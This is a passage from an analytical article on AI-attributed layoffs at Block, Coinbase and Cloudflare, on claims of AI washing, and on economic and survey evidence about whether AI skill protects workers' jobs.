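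Coinbase had a worse year for reasons that also have little to do with its layoffs. Its third-quarter revenue fell about 35% to $1.22 billion because crypto prices were unusually calm and people traded less, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Coinbase Q3 2026* (2026). Gains of $715 million on its own crypto holdings lifted its reported profit well above the adjusted figure of $77.7 million. Its share of crypto spot trading rose for the fourth quarter in a row, but that run began before the layoffs. The layoffs' effect on costs is easier to see. Coinbase lowered its full-year expense forecast, and Srinivasan (2026), in *Coinbase Q3 revenue drops 35% as derivatives, prediction markets gain ground*, reports that the company has been cutting costs through a smaller headcount.

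Cloudflare's third-quarter revenue rose 39% to $782.5 million, its fastest growth in nearly four years. MarketWatch's *Cloudflare's stock mounts a big comeback after fastest sales surge* (2026) credits demand for AI security products. But the company's net loss widened to $34.1 million, according to dpa-AFX's *Cloudflare Q3 Loss Widens* (2026). These figures don't establish that the layoffs caused either the growth or the wider loss. Cloudflare kept the engineers and salespeople who bring in most new business, so its growth is little evidence of whether it can manage with fewer auditors and lawyers. The real test is whether it makes expensive errors in its accounts or contracts, which can take years to discover.

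Service failures would be more visible but just as hard to interpret. Hesse complained about staffing, not about a failure that customers noticed. Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019 took down many well-known websites in November 2025, almost six months before its layoffs. If another happened now, critics would be quick to blame the layoffs, but they would have to show that the laid-off employees would have prevented it.

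### The charge of AI washing

Some critics think AI was never the real reason for many of these layoffs. Here, *AI washing* means blaming AI for job cuts made for other reasons. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has warned that some companies do this with cuts they might have made anyway, according to Axios' *AI becomes the easy alibi for waves of layoffs* (2026). In remarks on 20VC that Angelo quotes, the investor Marc Andreessen said that every large company is overstaffed, many of them by 75%, and that AI gives them all a "silver bullet excuse".

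The critics had plenty of evidence in Block's case. Dorsey admitted on X that the company had hired too many people during the pandemic because he had built separate organisations for Cash App and for Square, its business for shops. DL News notes that Block had laid off staff several times before without citing AI. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) adds that the company had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged.

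Investors can also reward a company for attributing cuts to AI. Block's shares rose more than 20% in early trading after the announcement, as Kurtenbach (2026) reported for the Associated Press. They might not have risen as much if Block had said it hired too many people. The reward isn't reliable, though. Cloudflare's shares fell when it announced its cuts, even though its revenue had beaten expectations, according to American Bazaar. Block now has another reason to attribute its cuts to AI, because it has begun to sell its internal AI tools to other companies and expects its first revenue from them in the last quarter of 2026. Buyers will be more impressed by the tools if they believe the tools replaced 4,000 people than if they think Block was overstaffed.

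Dorsey replied that blaming over-hiring alone "misses all the complexity" of a business that had expanded into lending and banking. He also said that Block had fixed the duplicate structure in 2024. Ahuja pointed critics to Block's gross profit per employee, which was about $500,000 in 2019 and stayed about the same as the company grew to around 13,000 people. It then rose to $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and would reach about $2 million in 2026 if Block met its targets.

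The last of those figures is weak evidence, because the layoffs produce most of the increase. Block expected $12.2 billion in gross profit for 2026. That is about $2 million each for 6,000 people, but it would have been about $1.2 million each for the original 10,000. The rise up to 2025 is more meaningful, since it came before the big cut. But Block had already shrunk by about 3,000 people from its peak, and it was lending more, which can raise gross profit without many more staff. Gross profit per employee would also rise at a company that had simply overhired and then cut staff.

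Ahuja's other evidence is more persuasive because it concerns particular work. She said that developers' productivity had risen by 40% since September 2025 with AI tools, and that a lending-risk model that used to take a quarter to build had taken a fraction of that time. Both gains came before the layoffs, and they make it plausible that Block needed fewer engineers. But a 40% gain would let a team produce the same output with about 29% fewer people (1 − 1/1.4), and Block cut more than 40% of its whole staff, not only engineers. Over-hiring may explain some of the difference.

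Part of the difference may also come from executives cutting staff because of what they expect AI to do later. Dorsey wrote that the tools were getting better every week and that he would rather act early than be forced to react later. Layoffs based on a forecast differ from AI washing because the executive sincerely believes that AI is the reason, but they don't show that AI could already do the work when those people left. AI has improved enough since February that the forecast looks better now.

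The charge of AI washing is less convincing against Coinbase, where Armstrong told staff about the weak market before he mentioned AI. Axios describes the causes of such layoffs as a "messier mix" of automation, cost-cutting and market pressure, and his email fits that description. Outsiders can't tell how many of Coinbase's 700 job cuts were due to AI and how many to the market, and Armstrong may not know either.

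### Surveys and counts of AI layoffs

Burleigh cites a 2025 study by Orgvue, a company that sells workforce-planning software, to show that cuts like these are common. She reports that 39% of business leaders had already made employees redundant because of AI. The section heading in her article, "Nearly 40% of employers are slashing staffers", is a stronger claim. A leader who had made one person redundant would count towards the 39%, just as Dorsey would with 4,000, so the figure doesn't show how many workers lost their jobs.

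Orgvue asked more than 1,000 senior decision-makers at medium-sized and large organisations about redundancies that resulted from deploying AI. It found that 39% had made such redundancies, and 55% of that group admitted to having made wrong decisions about them. That is about 21% of all the leaders surveyed, so the finding doesn't show that most business leaders regret AI layoffs. A "wrong decision" could also mean different things, for example cutting too many people, cutting the wrong ones or handling the cuts badly. Still, the 55% figure should worry executives who plan to copy Dorsey in under three weeks.

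Counts of announced layoffs are a better guide to scale. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off people find new work, collects employers' announcements and the reasons they give. In April 2026 employers blamed AI for 26% of 88,387 job cuts in the United States, or about 23,000, according to Business Chief's *Cloudflare CEO Announces Layoffs as AI Reshapes Business*. AI was the most common reason for the second month in a row. By the time Angelo wrote in May, employers had blamed AI for 49,135 cuts that year, nearly as many as in all of 2025.

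Goldman Sachs, the investment bank, counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That averages about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people in a typical month, so even April's 23,000 would be little more than 1% of the total.

These counts record what companies said. Measuring how many jobs AI eliminated would require knowing how many people each company would have employed without it, which no announcement includes. The counts could be too high, because a company that wants to please investors can cite AI when it is only one of several true reasons. A mixed decision like Armstrong's may also be recorded under a single label. Even when the mention of AI is sincere, one company may be cutting jobs because software now does the work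 and another to free up money for AI chips.

These figures could also be too low. Some companies have played down the connection between AI and their layoffs, as Estrada notes, perhaps to avoid frightening remaining staff. DL News includes Amazon among the companies cutting jobs because of AI, although Amazon's finance chief attributed its 16,000 layoffs in January to cost reductions. Layoff counts also omit jobs that companies leave unfilled after someone resigns. If Arora's marketing department shrinks by half that way, the 300 jobs eliminated by AI won't appear in Goldman's total.

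## Whether AI skill protects a job

A marketer at Palo Alto Networks could follow all of Arora's advice and still lose her job, because he expects departments like hers to shrink. His rule of thumb, quoted in AI Magazine, is that within three years, or by about mid-2029, companies will operate with "half of the people" in roles including marketing, human resources and finance.

Arora was forecasting what companies in general will do, not announcing a plan for his own. 20VC, in its title for the passage, claims only that AI "could" halve these teams. But he took his example from his own company. He said his biggest problem in marketing is that he has 600 people and isn't sure they all know how to deliver his tone of voice consistently. He thinks companies can already train the most advanced AI models to do this.

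Arora's complaint has little to do with whether the 600 can use AI. If a model reliably writes in the company's voice, he needs fewer people to write, and some of those he no longer needs may be excellent at using AI.

In the same interview, Arora called it a "fallacy" that AI will leave fewer people working. This is consistent with his warning if companies hire about as many technical people as they lose marketers and accountants, and he did say that his staff keep asking for more technical help. Total employment would then stay steady, but a marketer would benefit only if she could get one of the technical jobs, which probably takes much more than using AI well in marketing.

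### A contest for fewer posts

Suppose a department of 100 people will soon have only 50 jobs. Management gives priority to those who have learned to use AI. If more than 50 have learned, it chooses among them at random, and if fewer have, it fills the remaining jobs at random from everyone else. Each person's chance of staying then depends on how many colleagues also learn.

| People who learn AI | Chance of staying for those who learn | Chance of staying for the rest |
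|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50% |
| 25 | 100% | 33% |
| 50 | 100% | 0% |
| 75 | 67% | 0% |
| 100 | 50% | – |

Learning improves each person's chance of keeping their job whatever the others do, so the advice to learn is sound for any one of them. But in this example, skill doesn't change the number of jobs cut. If all 100 people learn, 50 still lose their jobs, and each person has the same 50% chance as if nobody had learned.

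The 50 who leave keep their new skill, which will help them if other employers are hiring for similar work. But Arora forecasts that other companies will halve the same departments over the same period.

Jensen Huang's remark that most people will lose their job to somebody who uses AI has the same problem. Burleigh also quotes his next sentence, "And so we have to make sure that everybody uses AI." If the number of jobs is fixed, teaching everybody to use AI removes the advantage he described. His advice can protect workers as a group only if it leads employers to keep more jobs than they otherwise would.

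Palo Alto Networks might not have to choose which marketing employees to keep, since leaving vacancies unfilled would roughly halve the department in three years. In that case, nobody in the department would keep or lose a job because of AI skill.

### What decides the number of posts

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a paper from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), describes two opposing effects. AI can replace workers whose tasks it can do, but it can also increase demand for labour by making workers more productive. Which effect is larger depends a great deal on how much more customers buy when a product gets cheaper, which economists call the price elasticity of demand. If the elasticity is 0.5, a 1% fall in price raises the quantity sold by about 0.5%.

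Suppose AI doubles what each worker produces and the price of the product halves. If *e* stays constant, halving the price multiplies sales by 2ᵉ. Each worker now makes twice as much, so the number of workers the company needs changes by a factor of

2ᵉ / 2 = 2ᵉ⁻¹.

| *e* | Share of original staff needed | Staff needed if there were 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 300 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 424 |
| 1 | 100% | 600 |
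| 1.5 | 141% | 849 |

Employment falls if *e* is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Arora's forecast matches the top row, where AI doubles output per worker and customers buy no more of the output than before.

That is a reasonable description of a payroll office. A company with 21,000 employees has to make 21,000 correct payments each payday, and it won't run the payroll twice just because it has become cheap to do so. It also files only one set of annual accounts. Cheaper finance work could let the company lower its prices and sell more, but not much more. If finance makes up 2% of a company's costs, halving that cost lets the company cut its prices by 1%. Even if *e* is 1.5 for its products, sales rise by only about 1.5%, and the company needs only 51% of its finance staff.

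AI's effect on marketing jobs is harder to predict. A company that can make an advertisement for half the money may make a separate version for every country and type of customer. But its rivals have the same tools and customers have limited attention, so the extra advertisements probably achieve less and less. Arora's forecast seems more likely to hold for finance than for marketing.

Software is different because companies want far more of it than they can afford. Cheaper programming makes it worth writing programs that nobody would have paid for before, such as an ordering system for a chain of three bakeries. Arora seems to expect *e* to be high for software, since he doesn't think he will need fewer engineers.

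High demand may not last, though. In *Automation and Jobs* (2019), the economist James Bessen described how machines took over about 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth in the nineteenth century. The number of weavers still grew, because most people owned few clothes and bought many more once cloth became cheap. By the mid-twentieth century people had plenty of clothes, so better machines reduced employment. Engineers also face a risk that weavers didn't. If AI agents can write the additional software almost unaided, software sales could grow rapidly without creating many engineering jobs.

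The formula assumes that companies pass their savings on to customers, but they may not. Genre and Parpais report that some 7,000 French firms surveyed in early 2026 expected AI to bring larger productivity gains over the next three years but no significant fall in their selling prices. If output per worker doubles and the price stays the same, customers have no new reason to buy, and the company needs half its staff even where *e* is 1.5. If the price falls by a quarter instead of half, the company needs 0.75⁻¹·⁵ / 2, or about 77% of its original staff, which is a loss of 23% compared with the gain of 41% in the table.

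The French firms expected AI to reduce employment only moderately over those three years, probably because few of them think it will come close to doubling each worker's output.

### The price of AI

Companies also have to pay for AI, and Arora said in July that it was too expensive. He told CNBC that the cost of using language models must fall 20% by 2027 and 90% by 2028 for the models to be useful to enterprises (Wilkins, 2026, *CEO Pleads With AI Industry to Stop Charging So Much*). Palo Alto Networks buys a lot of AI and would gain from lower prices, but other companies have complained too. According to ITPro, 89% of enterprises have scaled back AI deployments because of token costs.

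On the podcast a few weeks earlier, Arora had predicted that tokens would cost a tenth of their current price in three to five years, according to 许. That would be between mid-2029 and mid-2031, but he expects marketing, human resources and finance departments to halve by mid-2029. If large companies can't afford to use AI widely until its price has fallen that far, his forecast for those departments is probably too early. The faster fall in price he called for in July would make it more plausible.

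Cheaper AI wouldn't affect all workers in the same way. Suppose a piece of work costs $100 in wages. With AI, it needs $50 in wages plus $30 for the AI, so the total cost falls to $80. If AI then becomes 90% cheaper, the total falls to $53. The next table assumes that the price customers pay falls in line with the cost.

| *e* | Staff needed when the AI costs $30 | Staff needed when the AI costs $3 |
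|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 70% | 130% |

If *e* really is 1.5 for software, cheap AI turns a 30% loss of software engineering jobs into a 30% gain. For payroll clerks, it only makes the job losses come sooner. A company has no reason to spend $60 on AI to save $50 in wages, but it does have a reason to spend $6. The example is a favourable case for workers, because it assumes that each piece of work still needs as much human labour after AI gets cheaper. In practice, companies would probably also give the cheaper AI more of the work.

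### Jobs in the occupations AI can affect

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed American evidence. It uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, and follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure and compares employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

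Employment had grown by about 6% overall and about 4% in the group of occupations most exposed to AI, so there was no general loss of jobs. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the two exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

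Companies created this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed occupations left or lost their jobs less often than before, and this rate fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed occupations.

This result suggests that AI skill isn't the main thing protecting people. Young workers are probably no worse with AI than older ones, and Chatterji and colleagues found that early-career staff use it more heavily. Heavy use isn't the same as skill, but it is hard to believe that companies are turning away 23-year-olds because 50-year-olds use AI better.

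Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest another explanation. AI may replace *codified* knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, while raising the value of *tacit* knowledge, which they gain through practice. If so, knowing the job well would protect workers more than knowing AI well. For example, a new graduate who is very good at directing AI agents may still not know which odd figure in a client's accounts to ask about, while an auditor with 20 years' experience often does.

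They also looked at how people use AI, with Anthropic data that classify conversations with its Claude model by whether people hand a task over or work on it with the model. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds did worse in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation (a common measure of spread) of this kind of use. Where people mostly work with the model, employment was flat or rising, especially for older workers. This fits poorly with Arora's advice, because handing whole tasks to agents is close to what he means by being AI-savvy. The pattern is across occupations, so it doesn't show that individuals who delegate well are more likely to lose their jobs, but people who are good at automating work may be reducing the number of jobs for people like themselves.

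Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have proved that AI caused any of this, and there are good reasons to doubt it. In their main regression, which uses firms they could follow from 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. The gap shrinks to about 9 points once they account for the share of graduates in each occupation. When they also account for interest rates and remote work, it is 8 points and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The gap is also wider in ADP's data than in national surveys.

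Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued that the AI explanation for an earlier version of these findings was flawed. The Stanford researchers accept that more and less exposed occupations had begun to diverge before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. But by November 2022 the exposed occupations had returned to roughly their earlier relative position. The gap has since grown, from 15% in July 2025 to 19%, long after interest rates peaked. Accounting for education may also hide part of AI's effect if AI harms employment by replacing the knowledge that degrees teach. AI probably caused some of the gap, but how much isn't clear from the data.

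French researchers Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found a similar pattern in hiring. Their paper *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France in October 2026, reports that since the end of 2022 permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations whose tasks AI can most easily do or assist. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations and says jobs people can do from home tend to be easier to automate.

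Bergeaud and colleagues also found that fewer permanent contracts were ending, and that total employment at firms that use AI intensively wasn't significantly different from employment elsewhere. When fewer people leave, companies have fewer vacancies, so part of the drop in hiring may come from older workers staying in their jobs.

The Canadian evidence gives less support to the AI explanation. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. In November 2026, the agency found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics' account of the study says youth hiring also fell in jobs with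 little exposure to AI, which suggests that Canadian employers have been hiring fewer beginners in all kinds of jobs.

The Bank of Canada found that the risk of unemployment had risen for workers in occupations highly exposed to AI. They continued to lose or leave jobs at about the same rate as other workers, but had more trouble finding work once unemployed. The bank measures this change from 2019, so generative AI can't explain all of it.

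None of these studies found that companies were pushing out existing staff faster in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite one exception, a 2026 study of California by Hyman and others, which found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees. Otherwise, the change is mostly in who gets hired, and Arora's own plan also applies to hiring. Workers who already have jobs and don't need new ones are therefore in less danger than Fortune's headline suggested.

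### AI users and their colleagues

Comparing occupations can't show whether an accountant who uses AI has a more secure job than one who doesn't. Simply comparing users with non-users is also misleading, because they differ in other ways. Statistics Canada's *Workplace artificial intelligence use* (2026) reports that 37% of workers with a bachelor's degree or more had used generative AI in the past 12 months, compared with 7% of those with a high school diploma or less. Workers with degrees tend to earn more and lose their jobs less often whether or not they use AI.

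In the best study of the question, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2023 and 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, marketers and human resources staff, the three groups in Arora's forecast. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared how these had changed for chatbot users and non-users since ChatGPT appeared. As a check, they also compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with workers whose employers didn't.

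"Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects" found that chatbot use had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the 11 occupations studied, and ruled out an average effect larger than about 1%. Users saved around 3% of their working time on average, which is probably too little for an employer to reward or even notice. The study is now dated, since agents were of little use in 2024 and today's tools can save far more time. It also measured whether people used chatbots but not how well, so a small group like KPMG's sophisticated 5% could have gained a good deal without noticeably changing the average.

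Job advertisements suggest a much larger reward. PwC's *Global AI Jobs Barometer* for 2025 found that advertisements that listed AI skills offered 56% more pay than others in the same occupation. But PwC sells advice on AI, and the skills it counted include technical specialities like machine learning. An employer who wants an accountant who can build a machine-learning model is advertising a different job from ordinary accounting. In the American payroll data, companies changed how many young people they employed, not their base pay.

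Pay is also only an indirect guide to who keeps their job in a layoff. A direct test would compare AI users and non-users with similar jobs and records at a company that had laid people off. Employers have the data for this in their usage logs, but they have little reason to publish it, especially if the results might help former staff sue. Cloudflare's layoffs suggest that using AI may not be enough to protect a job, since its finance staff were already running agents.

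### Finding out who is good

Arora said that everybody must figure out "who's really good". Most of the early experiments found that AI narrows the differences between workers, which would make the good ones harder to identify.

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support agents whose company was gradually introducing an AI assistant that suggested replies. On average, the agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained around 30%, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. As a hypothetical example, if a weak agent resolves two cases an hour and a strong one three, a 30% gain for the weak agent alone would raise her rate to 2.6 and reduce the strong agent's lead from 50% to about 15%.

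Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found something similar for writing in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They gave 453 professionals, including marketers and human resources staff, two short writing tasks from their own line of work. Half of them could use ChatGPT for the second task, and they finished it about 40% faster than the rest and earned grades about 18% higher. In the ChatGPT group, the correlation between first and second grades was also only about half as strong, so how well people wrote without AI was a much weaker predictor of how well they wrote with it.

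A manager could conclude from that result that her old ranking of staff is out of date and she needs to test them again with AI, which supports Arora. Or she could conclude that the differences between them have shrunk and matter less, which doesn't support him. A 15% lead is easy to mistake for luck over a weekend hackathon, and replacing the weaker agent takes money and time that may be worth more than the difference.

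The results also count against the belief that some employees are beyond help, because the tool raised weak performers towards the level of strong ones with little or no training. Cruces and colleagues' Argentine experiment likewise found that AI helped less educated people most. According to 许's summary of Arora's comments to 20VC, AI assistants will greatly raise employees' average ability and reduce the number of people who manage internal processes. If he is right about average ability, he has less need to replace 90% of his staff or wait for them to leave.

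But AI doesn't always help weaker workers. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group for *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). On work that suited the AI model, consultants who started below average improved by 43% and the others by 17%. On a problem designed to mislead the model, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those without. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2023), Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small business owners in Kenya an AI adviser. Owners who had been doing well improved their results by about 15%, while those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse, apparently because they used it to take on harder problems.

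These experiments suggest that AI narrows gaps between workers when the task is clear and the model can do it, and widens them when people must choose the problem or notice a bad answer. All of them used models from 2023 or earlier. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which should help weaker workers, but agents leave people with less routine work and more choosing and checking. The gap between good and bad users may therefore be wider now than it was in the customer support study. KPMG's sophisticated 5% fit that view, though none of these experiments tested agents directly.

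A narrower performance gap between new and experienced workers doesn't guarantee anyone a job, either. AI helped new support agents more than experienced ones, yet young people are the group whose employment has suffered in occupations exposed to AI. Both can be true because an AI assistant that makes each beginner 30% more productive also lets a company handle the same number of calls with about 23% fewer beginners (1 − 1/1.3).

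### Who decides which jobs go

Arora returned to the subject at a Fortune conference in San Francisco on 7 December 2026. He said that "AI will only come after what you let it come after" and added that some humans are "working hard to make it come after your job" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *$375 billion CEO vouches for AI*).

This assigns responsibility very differently from Fortune's headline in July. A payroll clerk has almost no say in whether her company gives its payroll to AI. The chief executive and the people who build and sell the software do. Arora himself will decide whether the 600 marketing posts become 300. He could keep all 600 and ask for twice as much marketing, although competition and shareholders would make that difficult if the extra work brought in no revenue.

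At the same event, he said he would be "cautious of letting agents have agency just yet", because chatbots can give different answers to the same question worded slightly differently. Companies that approve mortgages or insurance claims must be able to explain each decision to a regulator, and he doesn't think AI is precise enough for that. He also doubts that people can check everything, since someone running 10,000 agents overnight would spend the morning clicking through approvals. His solution is AI that supervises other AI. His company wants to build this with its purchase of Applied Compute, so he has a commercial reason to emphasize the problem.

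Finance departments make many decisions that a company must explain to auditors and tax authorities. If agents aren't ready for such work in December 2026, companies will have about two and a half years to fix the problem, reorganise their finance departments and halve them in time to meet Arora's forecast. AI has improved quickly enough that they might manage it, but his caution about agents makes the three-year date look too early.

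Aneel Bhusri, chief executive of Workday, which sells software for human resources and finance, is gloomier. He told the same conference that in every earlier wave of technology he believed new jobs would make up for the lost ones, but that AI is the first wave "trying to replace the human brain". His main example in *Workday's Aneel Bhusri has seen every tech wave* (Lichtenberg, 2026) is a Workday AI agent that he says will carry out a full financial audit, leaving senior auditors to review the exceptions. He worries about whether junior auditors will move up or the industry will hire fewer of them. He expects the jobs to return eventually, but to take much longer than three or four years.

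If the accounting industry does hire fewer juniors, it will later run short of seniors, because people learn to recognise a suspicious exception by doing the routine work first. That shortage would take years to appear in any employer's accounts. In the meantime, AI skill does little to help a graduate get a job with an employer that has stopped recruiting graduates. Lichtenberg notes that internal PwC documents showed a plan to cut entry-level hiring in the United States by almost a third over three years.

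Official forecasters expect a far slower change than either man. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks will fall by 6% between 2025 and 2035, or about 85,600 jobs, while employment of accountants and auditors grows by 5%. The clerks' decline is about 0.6% a year, while halving a department in three years requires a fall of about 21% a year. Halving the number of these clerks would eliminate more than 700,000 jobs. The bureau assumes that technology will progress about as it has in the past, which looks too cautious for AI, so it probably underestimates the job losses. But Arora's rule of thumb would hold only if nearly every large employer reorganised within three years, and companies rarely change that fast even when the technology works.

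Companies also expect milder effects than Arora does. In a survey of euro-area firms that the Banque de France (2026) published in May, manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth, while there was no clear pattern in construction and trade. Growing firms may have more money to spend on AI, so this doesn't mean that AI creates the jobs. The French firms in Genre and Parpais' survey did expect some job losses over the next three years. They use AI mainly in support functions, where Arora expects half the people to go.
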